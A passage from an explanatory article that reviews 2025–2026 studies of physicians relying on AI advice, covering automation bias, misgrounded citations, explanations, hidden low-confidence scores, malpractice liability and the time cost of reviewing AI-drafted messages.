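The second study measured the effects of both right and wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 physicians working in dermatology who each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. The researchers did not plant any of the system's errors.

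The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted the system's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong. When the system was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%) and abandoned it in the rest.

Their view of the citations made a large difference:

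| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Reading the sources therefore helped when they exposed a weak answer, but reviewers usually accepted a wrong answer that seemed well sourced. This makes misgrounding especially dangerous, because the citation that should help reviewers find the error can instead lead them to accept it. However, the numbers in the second row are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, and reviewers already inclined to accept an answer may judge its sources more generously.

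The system alone answered about 88% of a subset of 192 questions correctly, so physicians who always accepted its answers might have scored higher than those who used their judgment. Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them, so an organization that wants to know whether review helps should measure both.

### When doctors did not copy the AI

The best evidence against widespread copying comes from a trial with 111 specialists in two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot. The chatbot took a history, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist.

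If the specialists had copied from the reports, their notes on these patients should have looked different from their notes on the others. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test orders and treatment.

This result is reassuring evidence that specialists don't copy the chatbot's reports wholesale in ordinary care, which the experiments with planted errors can't measure. But it is weaker evidence that they would have caught a mistake. The chatbot's reports directly contradicted the specialists' notes in only 3% to 6% of cases, so a wrong report had few chances to change a decision. If a specialist accepted a wrong diagnosis for one patient in 100, a comparison of whole groups of notes would probably not detect it.

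The specialists also had the advantage of meeting the patient immediately after reading the report, so they could ask about anything that seemed odd. A doctor who signs a drafted message often has only the draft and the record.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. In the NOHARM study, they often left out the chatbot's appropriate recommendations. Sánchez describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Reviewers therefore need to be skeptical of the wrong statements in particular, because telling them to be more skeptical of everything could make them reject more correct advice than errors.

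### Training and warnings

In the *NEJM AI* trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from the effects of AI errors. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to assign the course at random and test both groups with the same errors.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

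The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so the remedy depends partly on judge models. If all three were wrong in the same way, the light would probably be green for a false recommendation, giving the physician one more reason to believe it. Planted errors may also be easier for the models to detect than natural ones. The trial did not test the two kinds of warning separately, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little to the result.

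### Explanations

An AI's explanation could help a reviewer find a flaw in its reasoning, or make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from images and short descriptions. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

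| Advice shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Cases in which they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. Some of the gain must come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It had no significant advantage when the researchers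 kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, though this also left fewer cases where an explanation could matter.

The result for the list of five diagnoses is more worrying. Doctors routinely consider several possibilities, so the list may have looked like careful clinical thinking. Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistakes without AI, but that should be true of every group, so it can't easily explain why those given the list did so much worse.

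### Showing advice only when the model is confident

Software can also hide the advice that is most likely to be wrong. Designers usually assume that when advice is hidden, people decide as well as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

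The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. They handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. This AI was a conventional prediction model, not a text generator. It showed one group every score, but for the other group it hid the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

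For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong score reduced this to 50%. Hiding the score reversed part of this drop. But clinicians who knew the AI had withheld its score failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI. This effect was greatest among those who had not used AI in their practice before.

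Perhaps they took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. If so, the instructions failed to prevent this, even though everyone in this group had to confirm that the AI might or might not have assessed the patient as having it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients, so a gain in overall accuracy could still leave them worse off.

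A real system would probably do less well than this one, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones. A hospital would have to rely on the model's confidence to decide which scores to hide, so it would still show errors the model was confident about. The rise in missed treatment is another reason for an AI scribe to write that a patient's answer was unclear instead of leaving the field blank.

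### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Chanda and colleagues did this with every question, and their physicians still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed. Answering first may have prevented other mistakes, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately.

Having reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's has a more certain benefit, which is that it exposes disagreement. When a doctor's first answer differs from the AI's, software can record both and require a reason for any change. For an AI-written note, the clinician could enter the allergies, new prescriptions and examinations performed before seeing the draft, and a program could compare those entries with it. This would catch an invented examination or a missing allergy even if nobody noticed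 it while reading.

Forming a judgment without help may also maintain the skill that reviewers need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before their centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

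### Who gets blamed

Reviewers also have to consider what will happen if they disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports on a study in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The study had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

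When an AI had flagged the brain bleed, 72.9% of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. For the lung cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but jurors were more forgiving when the AI had also made it.

This gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI, or to order another test when it flags something. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, worries that doctors will order more scans and examinations to protect themselves. Sánchez classifies this as an untested hypothesis. The jurors also read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, and few real cases have set a precedent.

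When jurors learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. If a hospital measures its AI's error rate, that evidence could therefore help a doctor justify overriding the AI.

How a doctor reviews a scan can also affect whether people blame them for an error. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a hypothetical case in which a radiologist made an error. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after seeing the result. The study measured blame, not accuracy, but it suggests that the law need not discourage radiologists from first making their own judgment.

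Accepting wrong advice can also lead to a lawsuit. Sánchez notes that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians if they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the association wants responsibility to fall instead on developers and on hospitals that require the use of a product.

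The association has a good argument when a doctor can't check the information the AI used, such as an incomplete set of laboratory results. Making developers liable would also give them a stronger reason to prevent errors. But protecting doctors completely from liability would remove one reason for them to check statements they could easily verify. A fairer rule might depend on whether the doctor had access to the evidence and enough time to use it.

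### When review takes longer than writing

A drafting tool saves time only if reading, checking and correcting its output takes less time than writing from scratch. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to write a reply and one minute to read and tidy an AI draft. Without fact-checking, the tool saves two minutes. If the draft contains five facts and each takes 30 seconds to look up, a thorough review takes three and a half minutes, which is longer than writing the reply. Checking only the two facts that could hurt the patient if wrong would still save a minute.

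The Chinese trial allows a similar calculation with real figures. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each chatbot report, compared with about 4 seconds on the basic form they got for other patients. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without it. After subtracting the extra reading time, the saving was about 65 seconds per patient, so any further checking that took longer than that would have canceled it.

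Drafted messages often need a lot of editing, though short ones are easier to fix. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI drafts with what physicians would write. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. The researchers estimated this from how much the texts differed and did not measure doctors' time. Timothy Burdick, a member of the team, told Today's Hospitalist that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend longer on it than on writing a new one.

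Drafts that go unused also take up clinicians' time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings from such tools were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. They may feel this way partly because they check the drafts less carefully than they need to.

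Thorough review can be worthwhile when the errors are serious, even if it takes longer than writing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous error, and spending an extra two and a half minutes on each draft lets reviewers catch two-thirds of these errors instead of one-third. The extra review takes about 42 hours and catches about seven more errors, or roughly six hours for each. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a drug overdose, but not correcting the date of a routine appointment. If doctors can write the messages themselves faster and with fewer errors, the organization should not use the tool for those messages.
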